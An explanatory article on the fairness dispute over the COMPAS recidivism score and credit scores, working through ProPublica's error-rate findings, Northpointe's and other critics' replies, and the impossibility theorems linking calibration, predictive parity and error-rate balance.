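# COMPAS, credit scoring and the datasets used to test fairness in machine learning

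## What do recidivism scores and credit scores do, and how is their fairness measured?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that US courts and corrections agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that the errors in its scores differed between Black and white defendants, and published the data behind the claim. Computer scientists who study fairness in machine learning have since tested their methods on those records, which come from Broward County, Florida, usually alongside a few sets of credit records. Much of the dispute over COMPAS is about what "fair" means for a score.

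A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a person, that ranks people by how likely a future event is, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or a loan default. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers usually build the criminal justice versions. They pick factors that are associated with the outcome in past records, give each factor points according to the strength of that association, and add up the points. The total corresponds to an estimated likelihood.

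A score has an effect only when someone uses it to make a decision. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or hold them in jail. At sentencing, the choice may be between prison and probation, and a probation department then decides how closely to supervise each person on probation. A lender decides whether to grant a loan and at what interest rate. In each case, the decision changes at a threshold score, and the people who set that threshold are often not the people who built the score.

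### COMPAS and its use in court

Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that began the dispute, that the company's core product bases its scores on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs and how often the person got into fights at school. Defendants also agree or disagree with statements like "A hungry person has a right to steal", and none of the questions asks about race.

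Each score uses only some of the answers. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general recidivism (re-offending) scale uses 25 items and the violent recidivism scale uses 28. Other items go into the many "needs" scales, on matters such as housing or substance abuse, which help case workers plan treatment.

The software then turns the raw score into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a norm group, a sample of people from US prisons, jails and probation offices. Northpointe ranked this group by raw score and cut it into ten roughly equal parts. A person in decile 4 is rated riskier than about 30% of the norm group and less risky than about 60%. Deciles 1 to 4 make up the "low" band, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". In the composite norm sample of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ranged from −2.84 to 1.87, but the medium band covered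 only scores between −0.4 and 0.2.

A decile ranks a person's raw score against those of a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of re-offending. Northpointe cautions in the guide that deciles have only a relative meaning. The default setting compares women with women and men with men, but an agency can use a prison, jail or probation sample instead, which may put the same raw score in a different decile.

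Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that most defendants answer the questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and that each pretrial defendant receives at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched court and jail records for new arrests. For most of the analysis, they defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, a period they took from Northpointe's description of what the score predicts.

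Other places use COMPAS at sentencing, and the best-known legal challenge concerned this use. A Wisconsin judge refused Eric Loomis probation, citing his high COMPAS scores among other reasons, and Loomis argued that using a secret formula to help sentence him violated due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the score, but that the score may not determine how severe a sentence is, whether the person goes to prison or whether supervision in the community would be safe. The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written cautions, including that the weights are a trade secret and that some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

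Scores of this kind are now routine in the United States, though COMPAS accounts for a small part of their pretrial use. The Justice Department web page *Risk Assessment Landscape*, from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes wide use across the stages of a criminal case. The most prominent pretrial tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and offers free. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the PSA, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have introduced it statewide, that many counties elsewhere use it, and that officials complete hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The PSA uses nine factors and a public points table, whereas COMPAS uses a long questionnaire and secret weights. An undated survey, *National Tools*, found COMPAS in pretrial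 use in 11 counties with 4.3 million residents, and the PSA in 59 counties and five whole states.

It is less clear how much the scores change judges' decisions. Most jurisdictions leave the final decision to the judge, as Bao and colleagues note, but some attach automatic consequences to the scores. Kentucky, for example, automatically releases defendants whom the tool rates low risk. The policy debate has moved towards the conditions under which the tools should be used. California requires agencies to re-validate their pretrial tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. In the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (October 2026), Lisel Petis urged states to require a validated tool at the first bail decision but never to let it be the sole basis for detention.

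### Credit scores

A consumer credit score similarly helps lenders predict serious delinquency, typically a payment at least 90 days late within about two years. It is calculated from credit bureau records of whether the person has paid on time, how much of their available credit they are using, how old their accounts are, and how many recent applications they have made. The FICO score, the most familiar one in the United States, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score indicates lower risk, the opposite of COMPAS. Each lender sets its own threshold, and many set several, so that an applicant with a middling score is offered a loan at a higher interest rate instead of being refused.

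US law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race or sex. Researchers call such traits protected attributes and look for unfairness by comparing groups that differ in them. A formula that omits a protected attribute can still produce unfair scores, because other inputs carry some of the same information. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them reduces accuracy.

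Both kinds of score also depend on records, which have two common flaws. The first is label bias, or error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Police do not detect every offence or patrol every neighbourhood equally, so an arrest can be a better proxy for offending in one group than in another. The second, selective labels, arises because a decision determines whose outcomes are observed. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases that defendant, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

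### Counting the errors

Suppose a county scores 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, releases them all and waits two years. All the numbers are invented.

| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, re-arrested | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Group A, not re-arrested | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Group B, re-arrested | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Group B, not re-arrested | 12 | 148 | 160 |

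The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. It is 100 out of 200 in group A, or 50%, and 40 out of 200 in group B, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. In group A, the labels were correct for 70 people who were flagged and 70 who were not, so accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%. In group B, it is 176 out of 200, or 88%.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that harm very different people. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were labelled high risk. It is 30% in group A (30 of 100) and 7.5% in group B (12 of 160). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were labelled low risk. It is 30% in both groups (30 of 100 in A and 12 of 40 in B).

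Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk whom the police arrested again. It is 70% in both groups, with 70 of 100 people arrested again in group A and 28 of 40 in group B.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 30 wrongly flagged people in group A count in both. The false positive rate is calculated among people who did not reoffend, so it measures the risk that a defendant who will not reoffend is wrongly flagged. The positive predictive value is calculated among everyone flagged, so a judge can use it to estimate how likely a defendant labeled "high risk" is to reoffend. In much of the dispute over COMPAS, one side correctly cited error rates while the other correctly cited predictive values.

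### Comparing groups

The common fairness criteria each require one or more of these quantities to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. The invented score satisfies predictive parity because 70% of the people rated "high risk" in each group are re-arrested.

Calibration is more demanding. People with the same score must have the outcome equally often whatever their group, and this must hold at every score. Write Y = 1 for a person who has the outcome, S for the score and G for the group; then calibration requires that

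P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s.

The table does not meet this criterion for the low-risk label, because 30 of the 100 people with that label in group A had a new arrest (30%), compared with 12 of 160 in group B (7.5%). A judge who assumed that "low risk" meant the same thing for everyone would misjudge the risk for at least one group.

In 2012, New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) evaluated COMPAS on people on probation. Re-arrest rates rose from 9.1% in decile 1 to 64.1% in decile 10 and were close to the rates the agency expected. This is good evidence that higher scores meant higher risk among New York probationers. However, Angwin and colleagues reported that the study did not examine racial differences, so it provides no evidence about calibration between racial groups.

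Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The invented score has equal false negative rates, but its false positive rates are 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B. Equal opportunity keeps only half of the requirement. Among people who merit the favourable decision, the same share of each group must receive it. Here the favourable decision is the low-risk label, and the people who merit it are those who had no new arrest. The score fails equal opportunity too, because 70% of these people in group A received the label, compared with 92.5% in group B.

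Demographic parity requires that an equal share of each group receive the favourable decision, regardless of outcomes. The low-risk label went to 100 of 200 people in group A (50%) and 160 of 200 in group B (80%), so the labels don't meet this criterion. People who think the recorded outcomes are a product of unequal policing may see the exclusion of outcomes as the criterion's main attraction, while those who trust the records will probably see it as a defect.

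These 400 predictions meet predictive parity but fail the other four criteria. When base rates differ, adjusting the score generally cannot make it meet all five.

Most of these figures would also change if the threshold moved. ProPublica counted medium and high scores (deciles 5 to 10) as predictions of re-offending. Counting only deciles 8 to 10 would flag fewer people and give different error rates. Researchers also use the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. DCJS found 0.71 in New York, and Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* classes values from 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong". Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a tool can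 have the same AUC in two groups and still be badly calibrated between them.

### Benchmarks, and the trouble with "positive"

Researchers have proposed many fairness methods, which change a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a disparity of this kind. To show that a new method works, they usually run it on a benchmark dataset, a public dataset that different teams use to compare methods by common measures. The data ProPublica compiled became one of the most popular benchmarks. Bao and colleagues attribute this largely to habit, since a team that wants to compare its results with earlier papers has to use the same data.

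The same program often runs on recidivism data and credit data, which causes confusion because "positive" in statistics only means the class that the analyst has coded as 1. In recidivism data that class is normally re-arrest, so a positive prediction is harmful to the person and may mean jail. In lending data it is normally repayment, so a positive prediction means getting the loan. A false positive in the Broward County data is someone wrongly flagged as likely to be re-arrested, while in lending data with the usual coding it is someone who got a loan and then defaulted, which costs the lender first.

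Published papers have confused the two, and the confusion matters most for equal opportunity. Software commonly checks that criterion by comparing true positive rates, the share of actual positives whom the model predicts to be positive. This is right for loans, where the actual positives are the people who would repay. On the invented table, with re-arrest coded as 1, the same check compares the shares of re-arrested people who were labelled high-risk. That share is 70% in both groups, so the score passes. To compare outcomes for the people who deserved release, the analyst has to code "no new arrest" as 1 before running the check. Of those people, 70% in group A and 92.5% in group B got the low-risk label.

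## What did ProPublica find in COMPAS, and what did its critics answer?

Angwin and colleagues opened *Machine Bias* with two petty theft cases from Broward County. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse, and Borden had no new charges. Two cases picked for contrast can't show how often this happens, so the claim that COMPAS errs differently by race depends on ProPublica's analysis of the wider group of defendants.

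### How ProPublica counted the errors

ProPublica searched the county clerk's criminal records up to April 1, 2016 for each of the 11,757 people scored before trial, matching them by name and date of birth. An offence counted as recidivism if it led to a jail booking and took place after the crime that had prompted the score. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, or later charges for older crimes. The journalists used the sheriff's office's classification of each person's race.

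The error rates required people with two years of records, and dropping the others left 7,214. (Researchers later found a mistake in how ProPublica applied this cut-off, which left too many people with new arrests in the sample.) The journalists then turned the ten scores into a yes-or-no prediction. They merged the medium and high bands into one "higher risk" category, because Northpointe's guide says that scores in both bands "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. These are the resulting counts for the two largest groups:

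| | Low (1 to 4) | Higher risk (5 to 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The rates follow by division:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
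| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

The two middle rows show ProPublica's finding. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had put Black defendants in the higher-risk category nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. Northpointe based its defence mainly on the last row, which ProPublica had also published.

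ProPublica also tried a stricter threshold, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. False positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. For the separate violent recidivism score, ProPublica again grouped medium and high scores together. The false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 38% and 63%.

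Some of the article's summary figures are easy to misread. Angwin and colleagues called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people it flagged had a new arrest. That 61% is a positive predictive value, and it is more naturally compared with 45%, the success rate of flagging people at random, because 45% of all 7,214 people had a new arrest. The score's accuracy over all 7,214 people was 65%. The article also claimed that only 20% of people flagged for violence went on to commit a violent crime, but only 11% of the people in that analysis had a new violent arrest.

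### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

Unequal error rates don't explain why the scores differ. Black defendants might, for example, have had longer records or been younger. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. Using the 6,172 people for whom it had full case details, it estimated how the odds of a medium or high score varied with race, sex, age in three bands, the number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person was arrested again within two years.

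The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Logistic regression works in logarithms of odds, so the odds ratio is e^0.477, or 1.61. The odds of a higher score were therefore 1.61 times as great for a Black defendant as for a white defendant who was the same on every other factor in the model. This does not mean the Black defendant was 61% more likely to get a higher score, because odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence.

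Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a replication from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the formula that converts one into the other:

relative risk = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR),

where OR is the odds ratio and p₀ is the probability of a higher score for a baseline person. The baseline here is a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. The model's constant, −1.526, gives him a probability of e^−1.526 / (1 + e^−1.526), or about 0.179. Then

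1.61 / (1 − 0.179 + 0.179 × 1.61) = 1.45,

and this is the "45 percent". In plain probabilities, the white man has about an 18% chance of a higher score and the matching Black man about 26%.

The percentage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If both men have five prior offences, the same coefficients give the white man a 45% chance of a higher score and the Black man a 57% chance, so the Black man is 26% more likely to get one. ProPublica's figure of "45% more likely" is correct for the baseline man, but most readers would probably mistake it for an average over Broward County's Black defendants.

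The regression also omits most of the COMPAS questionnaire, such as the questions about friends' drug use or a parent's time in jail. It counts prior offences regardless of how serious they were. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of the score, but the regression's middle age band groups 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds. Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the remaining racial gap in scores must come from inputs that are correlated with race. Some of these may be questionnaire answers that the regression omits, and some may be age or criminal history that it measures too coarsely. The regression is decent evidence that a short list of facts about a defendant does not account for the racial difference in scores, but it can't establish that the difference is unjustified.

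### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan answered in July 2016 with a 37-page paper. The company's summary of it, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, says Northpointe analysed ProPublica's data and "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe based this on two properties, which it calls accuracy equity and predictive parity.

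Accuracy equity means that the score ranks people about equally well within each race, as measured by the AUC. There was little to dispute here, because ProPublica had itself reported a closely related measure, concordance, of 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* does point out that the company's graphs drew smooth curves through scores that can only be whole numbers from 1 to 10, and that the unsmoothed curves for the two races differ visibly. This is a fair objection to the graphs, but it does not refute the AUC argument, because two curves of different shapes can have the same area under them.

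Predictive parity compares the 63% and 59% in the table. Northpointe argued that these are the figures that matter to the people who use the score. It called false positive and false negative rates "model errors". Its "target population errors" were the share of flagged people who had no new arrest and the share of people rated low who did. A judge does not know whether a high-scoring defendant will reoffend, so a rate calculated only among people who did not reoffend can't guide the decision. ProPublica's general reply quoted Northpointe as saying that the inaccurate predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

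The company attributed the unequal error rates to a difference in base rates. If more people in one group have the characteristics that predict re-arrest, more of that group will score 5 or above, including more of those who are not arrested again. On this view, an unbiased score produces the pattern in ProPublica's tables when groups differ in risk. Several researchers soon proved a version of this claim, as Angwin and Larson reported that December in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

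Northpointe also objected that the merged threshold inflated the false positive rate. The threshold did raise the rate, but ProPublica replied that the disparity was "starker" with only the high band counted, since Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives, instead of about twice as likely. The disparity is starker as a ratio, which grows from about 1.9 to 3, but not as a gap, which shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11. The difference is large by either measure, so the merged threshold did not create the finding.

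Several smaller objections concerned how ProPublica handled the data. Northpointe found overlapping time intervals in one of ProPublica's files. ProPublica conceded the error, which affected four of 10,985 people, and said that removing them would not change the results. Northpointe also noted that different defendants' deciles might come from different norm groups, so a 5 would not always represent the same raw score. ProPublica answered that it had used the labels the software assigned. That seems the right choice for a study of what happened to defendants in Broward County, though it limits what can be learned from the figures about the underlying formula.

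### Does a given score mean the same thing for both races?

A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers outside the company. They wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS and did not endorse risk assessment at sentencing. They worried that a faulty study would discredit risk scores in general, at a time when such tools might help reduce imprisonment. Lowenkamp worked in the probation and pretrial office of the federal courts' administration.

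They mainly complained that the professions that rely on tests already have a standard way of checking a test for bias, and that ProPublica had not used it. Under that standard, a test is unbiased if a given score predicts the same outcome in each group, even if the groups' average scores differ. An analyst can check this by plotting the re-arrest rate against the score, separately for Black and white defendants. If one line lies above the other, the same score goes with different risks (a difference in intercept). If one line is steeper, an extra point on the scale goes with a larger increase in risk for that group (a difference in slope).

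Flores and colleagues took the 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's regression sample and fitted a sequence of models that predict a new arrest:

- With only age, sex and race in the model, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants.
- When the researchers added the COMPAS decile, the ratio for race fell to 1.09, too close to 1 to be statistically significant. Each extra decile multiplied the odds by 1.30.
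- A term that allowed the effect of the decile to differ by race came out at 0.99, where 1 would mean no difference in slope.

Critics of ProPublica's analysis concluded that a given COMPAS score meant roughly the same likelihood of recidivism for Black and white defendants. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

The re-arrest rates in each band allow a more direct check:

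| COMPAS band | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The re-arrest rates of Black and white defendants are close in the upper two bands and less close in the lowest, where Black defendants were arrested again more often than white defendants with the same label. The models hold age and sex constant as well as the score, so they test something slightly different from calibration in the usual sense, which compares people by score alone. On that comparison, the score is roughly calibrated between the races, and where it is not, it understates the risk of Black defendants. If arrests are an acceptable measure of re-offending, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that COMPAS exaggerates the danger they pose.

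The same models do show a significant difference between the sexes. At the same age, race and decile, women's odds of a new arrest were 0.61 times men's. ProPublica had used a different method and also found a gap, with 47.5% of women rated high risk arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. So by the critics' standard, the score was biased against women in Broward County. The county did not use the separate version that Northpointe offers for women.

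Flores and colleagues also argued that ProPublica had tested the tool on the wrong people. Northpointe developed its recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction, whereas pretrial tools should predict other things, such as failure to appear in court. ProPublica answered a related objection from Northpointe by saying that pretrial decisions are the score's main use in Broward County. The argument about the wrong people seems to me the weaker of the critics' arguments as a defence of COMPAS, because a score's effects on people it does not suit are still worth measuring. Flores and colleagues also said they were not addressing whether the county should use the score this way.

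### Facts in dispute, and measures in dispute

ProPublica published an annotated copy of the Flores paper, and its two replies to Northpointe cover many of the same points. Little of the argument concerned the counts themselves. Flores and colleagues built their own two-way tables and found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with the medium and high bands both flagged, and 14% and 5% with only the high band flagged. They described the second pair as part of a "somewhat different pattern", but both pairs show the disparity ProPublica reported. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of flagged people in each race had a new arrest, and that Black defendants had new arrests more often overall.

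The one real factual disagreement was over whether the score's link to re-arrest differs by race. ProPublica fitted a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different groups are re-arrested and can include people who were followed for less time. High-scoring white defendants had new arrests at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants. For Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently across races. The p-value was just under 0.058, so a difference at least this large would appear nearly 6% of the time if there were no true difference. Flores and colleagues replied that this was above even the conventional 5% cut-off, and that a sample of more than 10,000 people calls for a much stricter one.

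The critics have the stronger argument, and not only because of the p-value. ProPublica's own coefficients imply that low-scoring Black defendants had new arrests at about 1.32 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants. For high scorers the ratio was about 1.09, so high-scoring Black defendants were no less likely to be arrested than high-scoring white defendants. The ratio between high and low scorers' arrest rates is smaller for Black defendants, at 2.99, mainly because low-scoring Black defendants were arrested more often than low-scoring white defendants.

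ProPublica made a related mistake in its technical reply. It cited likelihood ratios, which divide the share flagged among people with a new arrest by the share flagged among people without one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own tables, 59% of white defendants with higher scores had a new arrest, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest, and those odds started lower for white defendants. For white defendants, they were 966 to 1,488, or 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, which is a probability of 59%. For Black defendants, they were 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or 63%.

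The dispute about the regression was mostly about its purpose. Northpointe called it a "reverse" regression, and Flores and colleagues thought that ProPublica had confused cause and effect by using a later arrest to predict an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was not trying to predict who would reoffend. It wanted to know whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who had the same outcome. That is a coherent question, and close to what the error rates measure. But including later arrest in the model does not fully adjust for risk, because arrest is recorded only as yes or no, and two people who both avoided it may have had very different risks beforehand.

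The remaining disagreement was about whose perspective to take. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The law professor Danielle Citron argued for the defendant's side, saying that due process exists to protect people from false accusation and that a 40% error rate skewed against one group is not acceptable. Northpointe took the perspective of the official who has to act on a score without knowing the outcome. A commenter writing as abegong (2016) pressed ProPublica's Jeff Larson on the same distinction, between statistical bias, in which predictions miss the average outcome, and a difference in false positive rates.

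ProPublica also argued that COMPAS seemed to overpredict reoffending by Black defendants and underpredict it by white defendants. It put 59% of Black defendants in the merged higher-risk category, although only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% had one. This argument treats the category as a forecast that everyone in it will reoffend, which Northpointe never claimed. The comparison also depends on the threshold. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, only 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants were in the high band, far below each group's re-arrest rate.

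Even people who know the data well can easily confuse the two perspectives. In the same reply, ProPublica wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. But those are percentages of the defendants who had no new arrest. Among the defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854) had no new arrest.

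## Why could a score be fair by one measure and unfair by another?

ProPublica and Northpointe calculated their competing rates from the same four counts for each race: people the score flagged or did not flag, with or without a new arrest. The rates therefore can't vary independently. A group's false positive rate (FPR) can be calculated from its base rate, positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates will differ.

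Within months of *Machine Bias*, researchers had proved two versions of this observation, one for labels such as "high risk" and another for the scores themselves.

### The equation behind the dispute

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) related the four rates in a single equation. She had already argued in the paper's first version (Chouldechova, 2016) that a score free of predictive bias can burden one group more heavily when base rates differ.

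The derivation of the equation starts with a group of N people with base rate p, of whom pN are arrested again and (1 − p)N are not.

- The score flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with a new arrest. The number of true positives is TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
- The positive predictive value is PPV = TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- The false positive rate is FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

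Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the odds of re-arrest in the group. The second is the number of people wrongly flagged for each person correctly flagged, and the third is the share of re-arrested people who had been flagged.

ProPublica's counts fit the equation, as any such counts must. For Black defendants, with p = 0.514, the product of the three factors is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448. For white defendants, with p = 0.394, it is 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235. These products are the false positive rates of 44.8% and 23.5% that started the argument.

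If white defendants had the Black defendants' PPV and false negative rate but kept their own base rate, their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.275, or about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. So a score that satisfied predictive parity and missed the same share of re-arrests in each group would still have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. That is the ratio between the two groups' odds of a new arrest, which redesigning the score cannot change.

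The actual ratio in Broward County was larger, at 1.91. COMPAS flagged 72% of re-arrested Black defendants but only 52% of re-arrested white defendants, which widened the gap, while the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it. One would expect this difference in the share flagged when applying a single threshold to groups with different base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an invented score that is calibrated by construction for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any single threshold, the 50% group has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than the 30% group.

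A designer can choose which rate differs between groups. The table shows each rate when the other two are held equal across groups, calculated from the equation and the Broward base rates.

| Rates held equal | Rate that must differ | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 63%, FNR 28% | False positive rate | 45% | 27% |
| PPV 63%, FPR 23.5% | False negative rate | 62% | 39% |
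| FPR 32%, FNR 37% | Positive predictive value | 67% | 56% |

The last row uses the error rates for all 7,214 people in ProPublica's sample. In that row, a defendant's chance of being mislabelled does not depend on race, but the "higher risk" label would be correct for 67% of the Black defendants who received it and 56% of the white defendants. The calculations don't show which row is least unfair, and they rely on the recorded base rates being correct.

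A score can satisfy both measures only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score makes no false positives. In the second case, PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. COMPAS was far from meeting that condition, since about four in ten of the people it put in the higher-risk category had no new arrest.

The same equation limits what a score can do within a single group. Rearranged, it gives the likelihood-ratio rule that reconciled ProPublica's figures, in which the odds among flagged people equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that this prevents scores for rare violence from achieving a useful PPV, whatever definition of fairness one adopts. In ProPublica's violence data, 11% of people had a new violent arrest. For half of its flags to be correct, the score would have to flag future violent arrestees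 about eight times as often as everyone else. The 20% PPV that ProPublica reported corresponds to a ratio of about two.

Chouldechova also worked out what unequal error rates do to penalties. Suppose a court gives everyone above the threshold a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not be arrested again, the average difference in sentence between the races is then

(long sentence − short sentence) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

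If a high score adds a year to a sentence, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants with no new arrest get sentences averaging 2.6 months longer than those of white defendants with no new arrest. If a high score brings help instead, as with some tools for people under supervision, the same gap in error rates directs more of the help to Black defendants.

### Why calibration does not avoid the problem

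Defenders of COMPAS relied on calibration as well as predictive parity, but a score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Among people who score 5 or more, a larger share of one group may have 9s and 10s. That group's PPV will then be higher even if each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. So the equation for labels doesn't settle whether a calibrated score could balance errors between the groups if it weren't divided into "low" and "high".

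Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it generally cannot. They consider scores that are probabilities between 0 and 1, and three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with score v, a share v have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
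- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are threshold-free versions of equal false negative and false positive rates. COMPAS deciles are not probabilities, but this makes little difference because an analyst can convert them. If 60% of the people in decile 8 in each group are re-arrested, the analyst can relabel that decile 0.6.

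The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the scores of any set of people with the same score add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Adding over all the scores, the group's average score equals its base rate p. But the average score is also a weighted average of x and y, so

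p = p × x + (1 − p) × y.

Rearranging gives

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

Balance requires both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates differ, so do their values of p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both only if 1 − x = 0, which means x = 1 and y = 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, everyone with the outcome must have scored exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

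The odds p/(1 − p) appear here as they did in Chouldechova's equation, and have the same effect. If a calibrated score averaged 0.60 for both Black and white people who were re-arrested in Broward County, it would average 0.42 for Black people with no new arrest and 0.26 for white people with no new arrest.

The proof applies whether the scores come from a formula that uses race, a formula that ignores it, or a judge who writes down a probability after reading the file. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to resolve the conflict. They argue that outside the two special cases, someone can always reasonably complain that a risk score is biased.

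Demographic parity adds further conflicts. It cannot coexist with calibration when base rates differ, because a calibrated group's average score is its base rate. It also conflicts with equalized odds, a relationship that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses in terms of base-rate imbalance. If two groups have the same error rates, the shares flagged differ by

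(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − FNR − FPR),

which is zero only if the base rates are equal or the flag is no better than chance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the data given to a model. When base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that could predict the outcome. The paper also extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them.

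However, two incompatible criteria can still nearly agree. With the error rates in the last row of the table above, the expression gives a difference of less than 4 percentage points in the share flagged. In the actual data, the difference was 24 points.

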